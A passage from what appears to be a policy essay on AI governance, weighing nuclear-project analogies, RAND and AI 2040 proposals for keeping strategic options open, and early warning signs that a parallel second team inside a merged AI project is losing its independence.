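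Other critics object to the Manhattan Project comparison because the government started and oversaw that project, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* stresses, and understood the technology it was paying for. Companies have led AI development, so a merged project would probably begin with their staff, habits and rivalries. That makes Google and Meta, which both lost their parallel teams, better guides than Los Alamos to its first few months.

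The historian Adam Tooze argues in *Against historic normalization* (2026) that people who turn to history in uncertain times tend to choose stories with a tacitly reassuring ending. Livermore and the two CERN detectors are such stories, and they support the most optimistic of the four forecasts, the one for ample compute and no deadline. Without them, that estimate would drop from 45% to perhaps 30%, while the other three would hardly change.

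Tallarita (2026), however, accepts part of the comparison. In *Why would anyone build it?*, he used Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb to study why scientists kept working on something they thought could destroy humanity. He found reasons much like those AI developers give today, and thinks some of the crucial dynamics are the same. If he is right, the nuclear cases are a better guide to how people behave in a race than to the institutions around them. That fits the forecasts fairly well, because the low figures for races rest mainly on behaviour, though the higher figure for ample compute depends more on institutions that an AI project may not have.

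### Keeping options open outside the project

A government could decide that a single merged project is too fragile to rely on for preserving alternatives. In 2026 researchers at RAND, which had studied parallel weapons projects in the 1950s, made a broader case for preserving options in *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path to Superintelligence*. According to Clark's summary in *Import AI 473* (2026), nobody knows enough about the next stage of AI to choose the best strategy, so the United States should spend money now to keep several available. RAND calls this "Freedom of Action".

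The choice of strategy depends on five uncertainties:

- how soon AI becomes too dangerous for the benefits to be worth the risk
- whether people and very capable AI systems can coexist stably
- whether countries can agree to hold back
- whether one country could gain a decisive lead
- whether anyone could suppress a rival's programme

RAND compares seven possible strategies. The closest to a merged project is a US-led consortium that would include China, pool compute and share governance. Others range from American dominance to a verified global halt, and one relies on markets and competition to make AI safe. To keep these choices open, the government would pay for safety research, tools to monitor AI development and verify agreements, security agency reform, and emergency plans.

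This national strategy does not depend on how many teams a project has, but it affects which forecast applies. A consortium with China would remove the closest rival state and might have no deadline, so a second team inside it would have a reasonable chance of surviving. An American project built for dominance would probably face both a deadline and a rival state.

The reasoning also supports keeping a second team, and it has the same weakness. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, emphasises that keeping options open is expensive. Another RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), proposes a strategy that also aims to maximise leaders' long-term options. The strategy would make the AI industry more resilient and prepare for rivals' military use of AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

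AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* goes further and proposes keeping many companies near the frontier. In its scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and they improve their systems slowly together until 2040. The authors, who include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommend this plan but do not expect it to happen. In an interview about the plan published by Rodriguez and Cox, one author calls a monopoly or oligopoly on AI "terrible" because a few chief executives or one president could end up controlling it.

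Plan A would solve several of the second team's problems by putting that team in another company. No single leader could take away its chips or promote its staff out of it. Slower development would reduce the pressure to concentrate compute, and public research would let outsiders check a safety claim without waiting for a board to listen. Researchers could still take a rejected idea elsewhere.

But companies that read all of each other's research may adopt the same methods and repeat the same mistakes, so some would have to deliberately keep using different approaches. The plan also depends on the agreement between governments. If that agreement collapsed, the companies would be racing again, with access to everyone's published research, and governments might respond by merging them.

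A country that still wanted a merged project could leave one capable company outside it, with its own compute and permission to train large models. That company would probably be a stronger check on the project than a second team inside it. It would also restore some of the competition the merger was supposed to end, so the founders would have to decide how much racing they could tolerate in exchange for that check.

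### Early signs of trouble

Internal pluralism usually weakens before a team fails the survival test, and a governing board could watch for this. The earliest signs are likely to be in staff choices. Several senior researchers may move from the second team to the front-runner while none move the other way. New recruits may stop asking to join the second team, or its managers may start to justify their plans by how well they fit the front-runner's. One departure means little, but five in the same direction within six months probably reflect what staff believe about the future.

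The next signs should appear in compute records. The second team's official share may stay at 20% while the leadership repeatedly interrupts its runs or moves them to older chips. Its largest run may fall further behind the front-runner's with each generation. The board should ask how many hours the team used and how many runs it had to stop, because the allocation figure alone won't show either.

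A parallel team can lose its technical independence even if its share of compute stays the same. It might start from the front-runner's base model to save time, copy the front-runner's training data, or let the front-runner's agents do most of the analysis. Each of these can be sensible, especially for a small experiment. The board should worry if the team no longer has the code and data to train a model without the front-runner's help, or if its researchers have not chosen a different method in a long time.

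A year without a dissenting safety report is harder to interpret. The models may be fine, a manager may be softening reports before they reach the board, or staff may have stopped writing them because the last person who did was not promoted. The board can find out by planting a known flaw in a test model and checking whether the second team finds it, how long the report takes to reach the board, and how much of the original finding is still in it.
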